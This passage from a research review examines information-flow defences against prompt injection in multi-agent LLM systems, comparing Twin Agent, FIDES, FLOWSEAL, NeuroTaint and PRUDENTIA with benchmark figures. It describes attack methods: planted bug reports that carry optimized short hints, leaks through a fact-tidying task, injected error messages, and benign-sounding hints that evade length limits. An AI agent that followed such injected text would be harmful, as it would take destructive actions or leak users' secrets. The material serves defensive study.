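When data passes between companies, the recipient can protect itself from false claims of trust by treating everything from outside as untrusted, whatever the partner's label says. But once the clinic's scheduling agent has sent a policy number to an insurer, the clinic depends on the insurer's software to respect the label that limits who can read it. The clinic therefore has to check the recipient before sending, and may want a contract or technical proof that the insurer enforces the same rules. The two companies also need a shared way to name people, because software can't apply a list of permitted readers if it can't identify them.

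Little of this has been tested yet. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and why. They list tracing across several agents as an open problem and found few systems whose records would reveal tampering. Their selection was not exhaustive, and they warn that many of the works on information flow had not yet been peer-reviewed.

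### Twin Agent and the short hint

Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent design assumes that some untrusted text must reach the agent that acts, so it keeps the amount very small. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material, and only a separate Safe Agent, which can't read it, can take privileged actions. At each step, the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test.

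The hint can be this short because the two agents already share most of the context. The Explore Agent only supplies what the Safe Agent is missing for its next step, such as the name of the function that crashes. A detector checks each hint for injected instructions, and in the software-repair version the Safe Agent's prompt includes a reminder that hints are untrusted.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, on 60 customer-management and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, and on 232 software repairs from SWE-bench with attacks planted in the bug reports.

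| Test and model | Tasks completed, single agent | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attack success, single agent | Attack success, Twin Agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

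Twin Agent performed nearly as well as the single agent, at about twice the cost per software repair. On AgentDojo, performance on Slack tasks dropped from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains in the other three areas offset this in the average.

When the researchers allowed no communication, every attack on software repair failed, but so did every repair, because the acting agent never learned what was wrong. As they raised the limit on communication from 50 characters to 200 and then removed it, the Safe Agent completed more repairs but also became easier to attack. They tested only 20 repairs and ten attack runs per setting, so the overall trend is more reliable than the results for any particular limit.

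A 100-character hint can carry much more information than the yes or no that FIDES can use. If it is drawn from the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, it can carry up to about 657 bits. Twin Agent therefore has no formal guarantee, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Its security depends on the observation that attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long texts.

They tested this with an attack designed for Twin Agent. An automated attacker refined short malicious hints over 100 rounds. A planted bug report contained an instruction to copy out one of these hints, and the Explore Agent complied every time. In 57 of the 232 full repairs, at least one malicious hint got past the detector, and in 11 of those (4.7% of all repairs) the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action.

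Hu and colleagues reran those 11 repairs five times each, the attack never succeeded, and they describe the failures as random. Such failures still matter if anyone may post bug reports. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who posted 50 reports would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. The reruns suggest that the true rate may be lower, though a rate of 4.7% would produce no successes in 55 runs about 7% of the time.

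In these repairs, the attacker tried to delete a file or write a secret code into one, neither of which looks like fixing a bug. The stranger's command in the four-agent team would be a tougher test. A hint such as "The crash occurs when the attached script runs" is 46 characters long, gives no order and sounds like something a coder needs to know. The Safe Agent also reads the code repository and the output of its own commands directly. If an attacker can plant text there, as Fu and colleagues did with error messages, the hint limit doesn't apply.

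Even so, Twin Agent is good evidence that dividing work between agents can protect a system as well as expose it. Attackers had full control of the agent that read the bug reports, but usually gained nothing because that agent couldn't act. The four-agent team also separates reading from acting, but its reader can send summaries of any length, and the orchestrator turns them into orders. The separation protects only if the channel between the agents is narrow and the recipient treats whatever comes through it as untrusted. It is less clear how much of the protection came from the division itself, because the detector and the reminder also helped, and the researchers didn't test a single agent with either one for comparison.

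### Whether everything ends up untrusted

Critics of information-flow control object that labels spread but are never removed. An agent that reads one web page is labeled untrusted for the rest of the session, and so is every agent it writes to. After a few messages, the software would block almost everything the agents were built to do.

How serious this is depends on the work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent finds in the data. Only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks did, compared with 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. To pay a bill, for example, an agent has to read the amount, whereas it can forward a web page without understanding it. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were of this kind, and they were by design, because the agent had been asked to follow instructions in a file that an outsider might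 have written. By this measure, the bug-fixing team is close to the worst case.

One response is to decide in advance which data can be passed on. The team's reader could choose the affected page and the type of fault from fixed lists, and the operator could treat those two choices as trusted. The coder would then be told to investigate a crash on the login page, and the order couldn't include the stranger's script. It also couldn't include the steps for reproducing the crash, so the coder would have to work them out. Costa and colleagues didn't include restricted answers like these in their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how much work this method would recover.

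*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) did test a planned release of secrets. Its system, FLOWSEAL, protects a personal assistant's private records. Each record carries its owner's label, and software intercepts every attempt to write or share something. Where necessary, a model that can't see the conversation checks whether the output reveals a protected record. This check can catch leaks in which the assistant never states the secret. In one attack, an outsider asks the assistant to tidy a list of true and invented facts, and the entries it declines to delete are the true ones.

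With FLOWSEAL, 0 to 3.3% of private items leaked across the tests. The assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best prompt-based defence. Secrecy labels therefore don't have to reduce task completion much. But the threat model excludes prompt injection, and the model that compares outputs with records can make mistakes.

Another approach is to track influence more finely, so that a message counts as untrusted only if untrusted text actually shaped it. NeuroTaint, built by Cai, Wen and Tang, checks whether an agent's action is similar in meaning to an earlier outside text, even if they share no words. If it finds no similarity, it tests whether the agent would still have taken the action without the text. It also records where information came from when agents store and retrieve memories. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, 92.1% of the flows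 NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of those that existed. On a score that combines the two measures, NeuroTaint reached 0.928 and FIDES 0.522.

The comparison is less damaging to FIDES than it looks. FIDES is meant to block anything that might be unsafe, so its guarantee comes with false alarms. Cai, Wen and Tang also say that FIDES misses cases in which a poisoned search result changes the agent's choice of tool. But under the policy that Costa and colleagues describe, a planner that had read the search result would be untrusted, and the software would refuse to run any consequential tool it chose. Cai, Wen and Tang may have tested a simpler version.

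NeuroTaint also examines logs after the event, so it doesn't stop anything. If an operator used it to remove labels from messages that seem uninfluenced, attackers could exploit the 6.5% of flows it misses. Costa and colleagues mention a more cautious method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which picks out the texts that matter to an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer can carry a better label because the model didn't read the discarded texts while writing it.

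The remaining reply is to ask a person whenever the labels would block an action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that critics have been making the wrong comparison. Many real agents already ask permission before every consequential action, so labels can reduce the number of questions by showing which actions are safe. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planner the policy, so it can take it into account when planning, and by letting the planner ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten.

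They compared four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The table gives the approvals needed across all completed tasks, and the share of tasks that needed none.

| Agent | Approvals | Completed without approval |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels fail the check | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

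With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, and both completed about three-quarters of the tasks. In a separate test of posting comments and voting on websites, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and blocked every attack, but those tasks never required the agent to read what strangers had written.

Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants, counting the questions and assuming that users would answer them correctly. Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its individual permission requests, which may mean that they pay more attention to fewer, larger questions. Asking a user to vouch for a document is a larger question, but a wrong answer is also more dangerous because every instruction in the document becomes trusted at once. For example, a user who skims a bug report and approves it also approves the script. Kolluri and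 colleagues suggest that the request should show where each piece of text came from, but they leave the design of that screen to later work.

### Use in real products

Microsoft's post *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announces the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, each piece of content carries a trust label and a secrecy label, the labels spread automatically through tool calls, and the software checks the policy before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft also claims in the post that most agents in production still rely on a defensive system prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions.

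The toolkit lets developers add information-flow control to their agents without building it themselves, but its release doesn't show how many do, or how many tasks their agents can no longer complete as a result. Claude Code, a widely used agent, applies a related idea by hiding tool results from its auto-mode classifier. But the agent still reads untrusted text and proposes the actions, and no label stays with that text when it passes to another agent.
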